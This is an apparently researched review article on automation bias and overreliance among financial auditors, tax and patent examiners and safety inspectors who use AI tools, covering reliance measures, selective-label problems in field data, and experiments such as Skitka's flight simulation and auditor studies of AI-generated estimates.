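# Automation bias and overreliance among auditors, examiners and inspectors who use AI tools

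## The reviewers, their AI tools and the measures of reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. Much of the early research on it concerned pilots and other operators of highly automated equipment, but it is just as relevant to reviewers, whose job is to check the work, claims or conduct of others. These include financial auditors, tax and bank examiners, patent examiners and safety inspectors. More and more of them start from something that an AI system has estimated, found, ranked or flagged. If a reviewer accepts a wrong output, the error gains a professional's approval, and people who use the reviewer's work have less reason to check it again. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a correct output.

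### What the reviewers decide

A financial auditor decides whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to change what a reader of the accounts would do. If the auditor misses one, investors buy and banks lend based on wrong figures, often until the company runs short of cash. A tax examiner decides whether a return understates the tax due, and by how much. A mistake can leave tax unpaid or result in a bill for someone who owed nothing.

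Bank examiners work for a financial supervisor, such as a central bank, and judge whether a bank holds enough capital and manages its risks well. A weakness they overlook can grow for years before it harms depositors and taxpayers. Patent examiners compare a claimed invention with the prior art, which is the public information that bears on whether the invention is new and not obvious. If the examiner misses the decisive document, the applicant gets exclusive rights over something the public already had, and competitors must pay for a licence or a lawsuit. Safety inspectors decide whether a bridge, an aircraft part or a factory meets the rules. A crack they miss can kill people.

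Few of these reviewers can examine everything they are responsible for. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a survey of audit regimes in several sectors, notes that scarce resources may force an auditor to choose whom to audit. Reviewers often use AI tools to help decide where to look, before they open any files.

### What the tools hand over

The simplest output is an estimate, such as a model's figure for the customer debts that a company will never collect. A search result is a list of documents, such as earlier patents that resemble an application. A risk score is a number from a model, used to rank people, firms or files by how likely they are to be in breach. An office can use the ranking to choose whom to audit. A defect mark is a box or outline on an image, for example around a suspected crack in a weld. A warning is a message that an indicator has moved out of its normal range, such as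 a bank's deposits draining faster than usual. Supervisory technology, the software (including AI) that financial supervisors use in their own work, can generate these warnings. A drafted finding is a passage of text, now usually written by a language model, that states a conclusion with reasons and needs only a signature.

These outputs can be wrong in different ways. A wrong estimate or drafted finding appears on the screen, and the evidence against it may be in the same file. But a search can miss the one document that matters, a ranking can put a dishonest firm in four-thousandth place, an image tool can leave a problem unmarked, and a warning can fail to sound. The reviewer then has nothing to disagree with. Drafted findings can also be partly right, so a user may accept one claim and reject the next. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins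 and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for language models generally. A single record of "accepted" or "rejected" doesn't show which claims the user accepted.

### Automation bias and the errors that come from it

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe users who grow less vigilant and who, in severe cases, side with the system against contradictory evidence. In a mild, everyday case, an auditor with 200 lease contracts reads an AI tool's summaries and doesn't open the contracts. Automation bias is a tendency, so it can be present even when all the summaries are accurate.

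Overreliance on an automated tool can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is following the tool's wrong output despite available evidence that contradicts it. For example, a tool assigns a sale to December, and the auditor approves the December revenue even though the delivery note in the file is dated January. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, a tool flags 12 of 40,000 bookkeeping entries as suspicious, and the auditor examines only those 12 and misses a fraudulent entry among the rest.

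The UK Post Office scandal shows how much harm commission errors can do in accounting, though the software was not AI. Kahn and colleagues recount how a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. Users accepted the system's errors despite substantial evidence that the output was wrong, and so favored the unlikely explanation that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves.

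Overreliance means accepting AI outputs that are wrong, or checking them less than their error rate warrants. If a tool misreads one scanned invoice in ten and the auditor compares only one in 500 with the original, the auditor is overrelying on the tool, even in a month when no misreading matters. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish this behavior from trust, which is a state of mind. A reviewer may overrely on a tool without trusting it much, for example to save time. A survey that asks auditors how much they trust their software therefore does not measure overreliance.

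Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to give advice less weight because it comes from a machine rather than a person. An auditor shows it by dismissing a model's estimate of bad debts when the same number from a colleague in the valuation department would have led them to revise their figure. Ignoring the model because it has been wrong all year, however, is sensible. Telling the two apart requires a comparison with human advice, and many writers use the term without making one.

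### Weight on advice

For numerical estimates, researchers commonly measure how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between them:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an auditor first estimates a company's losses on unpaid invoices at €2.0 million, sees the model's figure of €3.0 million, and settles on €2.4 million. The weight is (2.4 − 2.0) / (3.0 − 2.0) = 0.4, so the auditor moved 40% of the way to the model's figure. A weight of 0 means that the advice had no effect, 0.5 means that the auditor settled halfway between the two figures, and 1 means that the auditor adopted the advice outright. The weight is negative if the auditor moves away from the advice (ending at €1.8 million gives −0.2) and above 1 if the auditor moves past it (ending at €3.2 million gives 1.2).

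The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because it would divide by zero, and it can produce extreme weights when the two are close. With a first estimate of 2.00, advice of 2.02 and a final figure of 2.10, the weight is 5. Analysts have to decide whether to drop such cases or cap their weights, and the choice can change the average.

A weight of 0.4 also can't be judged good or bad without the true figure. If the losses turn out to be €2.4 million, the auditor's final estimate was exactly right. If they are €3.0 million, the model was right and the auditor's final estimate was €0.6 million too low. If they are €2.0 million, the auditor's first estimate was right and following the model made the final one €0.4 million too high. The measure works well for comparing groups, which doesn't require the true figure. An experimenter can show the same €3.0 million estimate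 to two groups of auditors and tell one group that it comes from a model and the other that it comes from a human specialist. If the average weights are 0.4 and 0.6 respectively, the gap of 0.2 is algorithm aversion.

### Agreement, overrides and the errors that get through

Many outputs cannot be partly accepted. The tool classes a file as clean or suspect, and the reviewer either goes along with that or does not. An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the tool's recommendation, and the override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers override. The rate is easy to collect because office software can log overrides without anybody knowing which recommendations were right. For the same reason, it does not measure whether the reviewers' decisions were correct.

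Suppose two reviewers use a tool that is right on 95 of 100 files. Reviewer A accepts all 95 of the tool's correct answers and 2 of its 5 wrong ones. Reviewer B accepts 92 of the correct answers and all 5 wrong ones.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 95) | 95 | 92 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 5) | 2 | 5 |
| Agreement with the tool | 97% | 97% |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
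| Acceptance rate for wrong outputs | 40% | 100% |
| Errors caught | 3 | 0 |

Suppose reviewers A and B each check the same 100 files using a tool that is wrong on five of them. Both agree with the tool on 97 files, but A's three overrides correct errors, while B's three reject correct answers. If each file has only two possible answers, A makes 98 correct decisions and B makes 92, fewer than the 95 the tool would get right unchecked. Agreement rates alone therefore do not show overreliance, and neither do override rates, which are 100% minus the agreement rate.

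The more accurate the tool, the harder it is to judge reliance from the agreement rate. If a tool is right in 95 of 100 cases, a reviewer who accepts everything without opening a file will agree with it 100 times, and a perfect reviewer will agree 95 times. A few mistaken overrides can obscure that five-point difference. With a tool that is right 99% of the time, the difference is only one point.

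The figure to ask for is the acceptance rate for wrong outputs, which is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepted. It should be read alongside the acceptance rate for right outputs (100% for A, about 97% for B), because a reviewer who overrode everything would accept no wrong outputs but would also reject every right one.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on used-car prices in which the two rates differed. The participants were 240 members of the public, with professional dealers and appraisers excluded. Each judged whether the asking price was reasonable in 16 listings, with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode the advice on 30.5% of trials, but this apparent scepticism was mostly misplaced, since 20.8 of those percentage points were overrides of correct advice and only 9.7 were overrides of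 wrong advice. They rejected about 28% of the right outputs and about 39% of the wrong ones, so they could tell them apart, but not by much.

The same experiment compared four displays, from a bare verdict to one with separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, each with an explanation. People made correct decisions 61.8% of the time with the plainest display and 66.9% with the richest. They overrode 43.8% of wrong advice with the plainest display and 35.4% with the richest, but that drop could be chance, since results on wrong advice did not differ reliably across the four displays. Accuracy rose because people followed a mostly correct tool more often, and even the best group stayed below the 75% that the advice alone would have scored. An audit firm that measured only the accuracy of final decisions would have mistaken this gain for better checking.

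Acceptance is also an ambiguous measure, because a reviewer who would have reached the same answer unaided still counts as having followed the tool. Experimenters therefore collect a first answer before showing the AI output, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out the usual calculations. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the tool's answer. Relative AI reliance is the same share, calculated only for disagreements in which the tool was right. Relative self-reliance is calculated for disagreements in which the person was right at first, and is the share in which they kept their answer.

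Suppose an examiner and a tool disagree on 20 files, and the tool is right on 16 of them. The examiner switches to the tool's answer on 12 of those 16, and on 3 of the 4 where the examiner had been right. The switch fraction is 15/20, or 75%. Relative AI reliance is also 75% (12/16), but relative self-reliance is 25% (1/4). The examiner switched at the same rate whether the tool was right or wrong, which relative AI reliance alone would not show.

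Researchers count overreliance in different ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found two main conventions, which differ when the person's first answer and the AI output are both wrong. If an auditor overlooks a misdated invoice, the tool also passes it and the auditor signs off, the older convention counts this as overreliance. The newer one excludes it because the tool changed nothing, and *Adjust for Trust* (2025) likewise counts only cases in which the first answer differed from the tool's. Both conventions are defensible, but rates from one can't be compared with rates from the other. The literature should also be applied to auditors with caution, because 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, mostly lay users or crowd workers.

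All the measures that separate right outputs from wrong ones need an answer key. The most direct way to get one is to seed errors, which means putting them into the material on purpose to see whether reviewers catch them. If an experimenter seeds 20 errors into a set of AI outputs and the reviewers catch 13, the acceptance rate for wrong outputs is 7/20, or 35%. Employers can also seed errors into live work. Ibrahim and colleagues list controlled studies with planted errors as a source of data on whether people's reliance on what they read depends on its being correct.

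Seeding also has weaknesses. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, or far more frequent, and a reviewer who sees an error every few files will start looking for them. The number of planted errors is also often small. With five wrong outputs, as with reviewers A and B, catching one more changes the rate by 20 percentage points.

### Why field data are hard to read

In ordinary work, researchers can usually find out whether a tax return was false or a firm was breaking the rules only if somebody investigated. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases the defendant. The cases with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample of all cases, because the decisions under study determine which outcomes become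 known.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem as a graduate student advising a company that made small loans. When loan officers approved an application that the AI system would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. There was no such record when they refused an application that the system would have approved, because no loan was made.

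Reviewers' omission errors would be hidden in the files that a tool ranked as harmless and nobody opened. Suppose an office oversees 1,000 firms and has enough inspectors to visit 100. They visit the 100 with the highest risk scores and find breaches at 40, a hit rate of 40%. That rate doesn't show how many of the other 900 firms are in breach. The number could be anything from none to 900, so the inspectors could have missed anywhere from 0% to 96% of all firms in breach. If they also visit 90 of those 900 at random and find breaches at 9, that suggests about 90 of the 900 are in breach. The visits based on risk scores would then have missed roughly 69% of the firms in breach, or 90 out of 130.

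A statistician could fill the gap without the extra visits by assuming that unvisited firms resemble visited firms with similar records, but only if the records hold everything that guided the choice of which firms to visit. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats the harder case in which the decision-maker acts on information that the records lack. For example, an inspector might revisit a firm because she remembers smelling solvent there. The firms she visits then differ from unvisited firms with similar records in a way that no database shows.

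*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes one remedy, which is to give human decision-makers the AI recommendation in a randomly chosen subset of cases while they still decide every case. In a trial of inspections, both groups of firms would come from the same pool, so on average they would contain the same number of breaches, known or not. If inspectors with the tool find more breaches, they must have missed fewer. This assumes that whether a firm is in breach does not depend on how the inspectors came to choose it. As D'Amour explains, the trial can measure the difference between people with the tool and people without it, but it gives only a range for how well the tool would do alone, because some of the cases the tool would have picked never got a human decision that revealed the outcome.

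The other remedy is to investigate some files at random, as the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains how. The agency's National Research Program draws a random sample of roughly 15,000 tax returns a year, spread across income groups, and examiners go through each one almost line by line. Its operational audits instead target returns with a high risk score and look at particular issues. The IRS leaves these audits out of its estimate of how much income individuals misreport, a component of a total tax gap then put at $441 billion. In the paper's simulations on data from the random audits of 2006 to 2014, choosing returns purely by predicted yield did well at finding unpaid tax but gave a substantially biased picture of taxpayers as a whole. A small amount of random selection greatly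 reduced the bias.

Random audits are a burden, especially on honest taxpayers, and the sample had been shrinking. Even a line-by-line examination misses some misreporting, and the IRS adjusts its estimates to account for this.

The same caution applies to statistics on auditors themselves. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audits chosen partly by risk and partly at random. Its headline figure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked sufficient evidence for the opinion. For the four largest firms, that share fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. Canada's audit regulator reported significant findings in 34%, 24% and 23% of files over the same three years, along with growing use of AI tools in audits (CPAB, 2026).

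These percentages do not separate audits that used AI tools from audits that did not, so they cannot show whether the software caused the American drop. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?*, a 2026 post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, put the odds that random variation explains the drop at 1 in 14,000, but left open whether audit practice, the method of inspection or the regulator's posture had changed. The inspected files may not be representative, and a deficiency does not necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong, as the CAQ, the audit industry's own body, points out in *PCAOB Inspection Reports*.

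## How a wrong AI output comes to be accepted

Suppose an AI tool has filled in the length of each of a company's 200 leases, and an auditor is checking the entries against the contracts. One entry is ten years. The contract gives that length on page 3, but an amendment on page 41 shortens the lease to six years. The auditor finds the ten years on page 3, ticks the entry and moves on. If the entry had been blank, she would have had to read on until she was sure of the answer, but because the tool had supplied one, she only had to find something that agreed with it.

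She might also have seen the amendment and assumed it was an unsigned draft. Or, after 150 correct entries, she might not have opened the contract at all. These all lead to the same commission error, but a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, a rule that auditors must open every contract would help if she had stopped opening them, but not if she opens them and stops reading at page 3.

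### The first figure on the screen

Anchoring is the tendency for a final judgment to stay close to the first value a person saw. In the best-known demonstration, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

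An AI estimate usually contains useful information, so an auditor who gives it a lot of weight is not necessarily anchoring on it. Anchoring is easier to identify when the audit file shows that the model left out a large customer that has gone bankrupt. An auditor who knows about the omission and still ends up close to the model's figure has probably anchored on it.

The output also affects which evidence reviewers look for, as with the lease, and how far they search depends partly on the work involved. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises a review of clinical decision support, which found that the effort of checking is one influence on whether users follow incorrect advice. It also summarises research which found that explanations reduce overreliance when checking the output is easy compared with solving the task alone, though they can also increase it. An auditor can compare a figure with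 an invoice in seconds, but if a tool reports that none of the 200 leases contains a right to terminate early, checking that takes about as long as reading the leases.

### An aid that failed on 12 of 100 events

Much of the later research builds on an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes it. Eighty undergraduates worked on a simplified flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a symbol over a moving target while watching gauges for readings in the red and a map for points where they had to press a button. They faced 100 gauge and map events over eight trials, each lasting a little more than eight minutes.

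Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. It gave a correct message for 88 events, no message for six and a wrong instruction for the other six. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The other half of the students used only the gauges and the map.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a message, while students without the aid missed 0.18. Both groups saw the same events on the same screen, so the comparison shows that the aid caused these omission errors. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one of them followed none, and 23% followed all six.

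Yet the students with the aid scored better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for those without it. The breakdown below shows why. Its two middle rows are calculated by subtraction, using Skitka's reported errors and totals.

| Events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct message | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| 6 with no message | 5.82 | 3.56 |
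| 6 with a wrong instruction | about 6 | 2.08 |
| All 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 |

The aid prevented about 11 errors on routine events and added about 6 on the events where it failed, so removing it because of the omission and commission errors would have increased the average student's total errors. But someone who looked only at the total would have kept the aid without knowing that students were missing events they would otherwise have caught.

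Which choice is better depends on how much harm each error does. The experiment counted all 100 events equally. On these scores, the aid would do more harm than good if an error on one of the 12 events where it failed were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a routine error. In an audit, the difference could easily be larger. A tool that speeds up invoice matching but makes auditors overlook one fraudulent contract may be worse than no tool, even if they make fewer mistakes in total.

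The total of 88.67 is also barely higher than the 88 a student would have scored by doing exactly what the aid indicated. The students had gauges that were never wrong, and could have used them to correct all 12 of the aid's failures.

The students underestimated the aid, so excessive trust is not an obvious explanation for their errors. The aid gave notice of 94% of events, but their average estimate was about 81%. Their errors were more clearly linked to how responsible they felt. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But they answered these questions after the task, so some may have been explaining their behavior in hindsight.

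Another group of students made the same kinds of errors in a second experiment. All 144 had the aid, and on average they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. However, the simulation differs from a reviewer's work in ways that affect the error rates. The joystick needed constant attention, and a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded, whereas an amendment on page 41 remains there for the reviewer to find.

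### Not looking, or looking and discounting

The students who followed wrong instructions may not have checked the gauges, or may have checked them and believed the aid instead. Skitka tested this with three written scenarios, set in an aircraft, a car and a nuclear power plant. In the aircraft scenario, 70 students read that a computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. They then chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions that varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges. The text stated the contrary evidence, so nobody had to search for it.

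Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01 in the aircraft scenario, −0.01 in the car scenario (69 students) and 0.04 in the nuclear scenario (61 students). It should have been clearly positive if the students had been discounting the gauges. In the aircraft scenario, students generally followed whichever source was more reliable, although some leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges. Skitka concluded that participants made commission errors in the simulation because they stopped searching too early.

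In the simulation, the wrong instructions usually told students to do something, while the gauges indicated that they should do nothing or something else. Some of the commission errors might therefore reflect a preference for acting. In the nuclear scenario, students leaned towards whichever source indicated a shutdown, whether it was the computer (an average of 0.36) or the gauges (−0.38). This could matter for reviewers, because a flagged file calls for more work and a passed file does not. A preference for action would make false alarms harder to dismiss, but it would not explain why reviewers accept a tool's output when it wrongly passes a file.

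Skitka's conclusion fits the auditor who stops reading at page 3, and it implies that showing her the amendment would prevent the error. But a reviewer with a full caseload might have the contrary evidence on the screen and still not register it, whereas a student who reads one short scenario with no other task has every reason to take it in.

### Attention and the run of correct outputs

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explained both kinds of error by how people divide their attention. In their model, a person with several things to do at once shifts some attention from checking the tool to the other tasks. How much they shift depends on how reliable the tool has been, how consistent that reliability has been, the workload, and the person, including their attitude to technology and their current state.

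The person may then stop looking at the underlying evidence, which is Skitka's explanation, or may look at it without taking it in. For the second explanation, Parasuraman and Manzey drew on experiments in which some participants opened the readings that contradicted a wrong diagnosis but followed the diagnosis anyway.

When a reviewer skips a check and the output was right, they have saved time without harm, so they check less on later cases. They become more careful if they find out that they accepted a wrong output. A reliable tool is right almost every time, and reviewers often don't learn of the errors they accept. A pilot may notice the effect of a wrong instruction within seconds, but an auditor who accepts a wrong lease term may never hear about it.

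Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this line of research in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). Checking a reliable instrument less often than an unreliable one is sensible, and even a perfect checking schedule will miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove that the person was careless. To show carelessness, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have checked and show that they checked less. Judging overreliance against the tool's error rate meets the objection, but few employers know that rate well enough to do so.

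Research on visual search suggests another reason to expect people to miss an AI system's errors when those errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, about 16% when one in ten did, and about 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything give up sooner and answer "nothing there" more readily.

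Part of this effect may come from hasty key presses. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let participants correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used a harder task, searching simulated X-ray images of luggage, and found that people still missed many rare targets when they could correct themselves.

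For a reviewer, the rare target is the wrong output. The rates from the 2005 experiment may not carry over to document review. If they did, a reviewer who checked 1,000 outputs from a tool that was wrong 10% of the time would miss 16 of the 100 errors. With a tool that was wrong 1% of the time, the same reviewer would miss 3 of 10. Each error would be almost twice as likely to get through, but far fewer would. Results can therefore improve even as reviewers catch a smaller share of errors, as the flight simulation also showed. The lower catch rate becomes a serious problem when the few remaining errors are the most harmful ones, or when an office has reduced its other checks because a person is reviewing everything.

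### Checking figures from corporate reports

The task in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) is much closer to a reviewer's work, although the 2,784 participants were crowd workers in the United States, not auditors. Each participant saw ten tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI system, and decided whether each figure was right. The source table and the rules for deciding which figures counted were on the same screen.

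The researchers had set the "AI" figures by hand, so they knew which were wrong. They modelled the errors on mistakes that language models had made in earlier work on the same kind of table. The ideas they tested came from survey research, where office staff check codes already assigned to respondents' answers. According to that research, checkers save effort, use rules of thumb, are less critical of sources they like and expect a system to follow some logic.

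Beck and colleagues randomly varied three features of the task. The first three AI figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. Some participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while others also had to type in the right value. Half could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of the £1.95 payment, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The results cover only the last seven tables, in which four AI figures were wrong and three were right.

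Participants caught 82% of slips such as confused digits, and about 77% of errors in which the AI's figure appeared in the table but belonged to a different year or category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors of understanding, in which the figure broke one of the definition rules, even though the rules were at the bottom of the screen.

Lack of knowledge also led participants to reject correct AI output. Only 21% accepted one correct figure, because recognising it as correct required knowing that companies can calculate emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. Not understanding the rules could therefore make the same person seem too trusting of the AI on one table and too sceptical on another.

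Participants flagged fewer figures when they had to type in the right value, so they accepted more wrong figures and rejected fewer right ones. These changes roughly cancelled out in the accuracy score, which was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it. A regression that adjusted for participants' characteristics found no reliable difference. An office that requires reviewers to write a justification when they override a tool, but not when they agree with it, could see the same changes without a drop in its accuracy figures.

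Neither the bonus nor the accuracy of the first three figures made a meaningful difference. The second result is evidence against a simple version of the idea that a run of correct outputs makes people careless. But three outputs are a short run, and participants then met errors in more than half of the remaining tables, so the experiment could not show what happens after 150 correct entries. Participants averaged 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each later one, which could mean fading attention or just practice. They spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones.

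Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Among them, those with more favorable views accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, while the skeptics rejected more correct figures. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the skeptics may explain their higher accuracy.

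That advantage would also depend on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose a sceptical reviewer catches 75% of wrong figures and accepts 75% of right ones, while an enthusiast catches 60% and accepts 85%. If four of seven figures are wrong, as in this experiment, the sceptic makes the correct decision 75% of the time and the enthusiast 71%. If only 5% are wrong, the sceptic is still correct 75% of the time, but the enthusiast is correct 84% of the time. An audit firm that picked sceptics as reviewers because of this experiment would catch more errors, but with an accurate tool it would also get many more false alarms.

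Auditors do something similar when they trace a figure in the accounts to an invoice or a contract, and they meet the same errors: a transposed digit, the wrong period, the wrong category, or a figure that breaks an accounting rule. Professional training should help most with catching broken accounting rules, though the experiment can't show by how much. An auditor also signs for the result, can ask the company for an explanation, and works on a file for weeks, whereas the crowd workers had ten tables.

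Other differences suggest that auditors could do worse. The crowd workers were given the right table and didn't have to look for it. They also found errors often, so the rare-target effect had little chance to appear. Because every participant saw an AI figure, the experiment doesn't show how many of the accepted errors the figure caused. People working from the tables alone might have made some of the same mistakes on the definition rules. Skitka's experiment included a group that worked without the aid, so it remains the stronger evidence that an automated aid causes errors.

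### Longer documents

Reviewers often give a single verdict on a whole drafted finding or summary. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examined machine-written summaries that human annotators had approved as faithful to the source document. Five language models then judged each summary sentence by sentence. In four collections, 2%, 7%, 14% and 40% of the approved summaries contained at least one sentence that all five models flagged. An annotator reread the flagged sentences in up to 25 of these summaries from each collection and confirmed errors, including invented content and overstatement. The true miss rate is unknown because nobody planted the errors, and all five models may be too strict. Still, the pattern is consistent with reviewers accepting a wrong sentence because the rest of the summary is accurate.

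People miss some of the obvious mistakes that developers sometimes assume they will notice. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) evaluated a language model's checks on about 7,000 fields from 200 applications and classed 76% of the checks as needing no human intervention. These included checks that were wrong in a way an evaluator could recognise at once, such as a misplaced digit. In the emissions experiment, people who were looking for errors missed 18% of such slips. An evaluator at work also doesn't know beforehand which checks are among the 24% that need intervention.

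Several recent studies test whether language models can catch errors planted in documents. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes planting contradictions in research manuscripts, for example by changing a speed-up in the abstract to 2.5 times when the results give 2.25. Such manuscripts would work equally well in an experiment with human reviewers, because each contains the evidence against its own errors.

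In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers put deliberate errors into data that people had extracted from ten documents and had a language model check it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates. It caught none of the 40 entries that the researchers had moved to the wrong row or column. It marked these entries correct and cited page numbers as support. A human reviewer who received that report would have to open the cited pages to discover the errors.

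## Financial auditors and AI estimates

Some figures in a company's accounts have to be estimated. A bank, for example, estimates how much of the money it has lent will not be repaid and deducts that amount, the loan-loss allowance, from the value of its loans. A larger allowance lowers reported earnings, so managers often have a reason to prefer a small one. The auditor has to decide whether their figure is reasonable.

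In experiments on estimates like this, auditors often gave an AI system's evidence less weight than the same evidence from a person, the opposite of what the flight simulation would suggest. However, these experiments tested whether auditors would use AI evidence presented as sound, not whether they would notice when it was wrong.

### How an auditor tests an estimate

Suppose a borrower owes a bank $10 million and is about to default. If the building that secures the loan would sell for $9 million, the bank stands to lose $1 million. If the bank values the building at $9.8 million instead, the expected loss shrinks to $200,000. Nobody has sold the building, so the auditor can't compare either value with a sale price.

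The auditor can still test how management reached its figure. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, describe typical steps in a fictional audit of an insurer. The audit team tests the company's internal controls, repeats the calculations, traces the underlying data to their sources and compares earlier estimates with what later happened (a look-back analysis). The audit firm also makes its own estimate and compares it with management's.

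Few auditors can value a building or a patent themselves, so audit firms employ valuation specialists. An AI estimate can replace the specialist's figure. *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates* (Ulla and Commerford, 2023) describes a Deloitte platform that checks key inputs and produces independent valuations for audits of investment funds.

If the firm's estimate differs from management's, the auditor has to find out why and decide how large a correction, called an audit adjustment, to propose. Auditing standards require auditors to assess a specialist's assumptions as well as the conclusion. According to research that Commerford and Holman review, auditors sometimes scan a specialist's memo for its conclusion and sometimes disregard evidence that contradicts the client. Auditors' treatment of human specialists is therefore a useful comparison for their treatment of AI, but not a standard of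 good judgment.

### The same evidence from a person or a machine

In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) tested whether auditors respond differently to identical evidence when it comes from an AI system rather than a human specialist. The numbers here come from an earlier working version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*. The participants were 170 auditors from the four largest firms, all at the rank of senior, with about four years' experience on average. Only 4% had worked with an AI system on an audit.

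The auditors read about a fictional client, Heartland National Bank. Property prices had risen quickly, so the bank's appraisals of the buildings that secured its loans were out of date. The bank and the audit firm agreed that the values should go up, but not by how much. The audit firm had used three indices of commercial property prices, while management had used only the two that gave the highest values. The audit firm calculated that the bank's earnings were overstated by $28 million. Management was confident in its method and preferred not to change anything. Each auditor then proposed an adjustment.

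The researchers told some auditors that the audit firm's evidence came from its valuation specialists, and told others that it came from an AI system called Amadeus. The method and the resulting reports were the same for both groups. Both groups also read that the firm considered the source's predictions reasonably accurate and had approved the source for audit evidence.

The researchers also varied how the bank had updated its property values. In the more structured version, the bank applied monthly index data to all the properties in the same way. In the less structured version, it relied on the judgment of loan officers and credit analysts, who used brokers' opinions and their own research. The bank's values were equally high in both versions. The published article calls the first kind of input relatively objective and the second relatively subjective.

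The table shows the average adjustment in each group, with its share of the $28 million difference in brackets.

| Source of the audit firm's evidence | Bank's process less structured | Bank's process more structured |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | $22.1m (79%) | $19.8m (71%) |
| AI system | $19.9m (71%) | $11.2m (40%) |

The percentages resemble weight on advice, but they are measured from management's figure instead of the auditor's own first estimate. Auditors with AI evidence proposed adjustments $8.6 million smaller than auditors with the same evidence from people when the bank's process was more structured. The gap was only $2.2 million when the process was less structured, and could be due to chance.

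The auditors' ratings of the bank's evidence suggest how this happened. Auditors rated that evidence more highly when the process was more structured, whether the opposing evidence came from a person or an AI system. But a higher rating led to a clearly smaller adjustment only when the opposing evidence came from the AI system. The AI system made auditors more willing to act on the bank's evidence without making them rate it more highly.

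Auditors also had more doubts about the AI system's expertise than about the human specialists'. The main result held when the researchers controlled for these doubts, so the doubts do not seem to explain all of it. But the auditors reported them after proposing the adjustment, and some may have been justifying the decision they had just made.

The extra effect of structure was statistically reliable only after the researchers dropped 29 of the 199 auditors who gave usable responses. Those 29 had given a wrong answer about who had produced the evidence or how the bank had made its estimate. Twenty-one of them were in the two AI groups, including 12 in the group that proposed the smallest adjustments. With all 199 auditors included, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect) was 0.16 rather than 0.02. Inattentive participants add noise, which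 may be why the result weakened, but dropping far more people from one group than from another can also make the groups less comparable.

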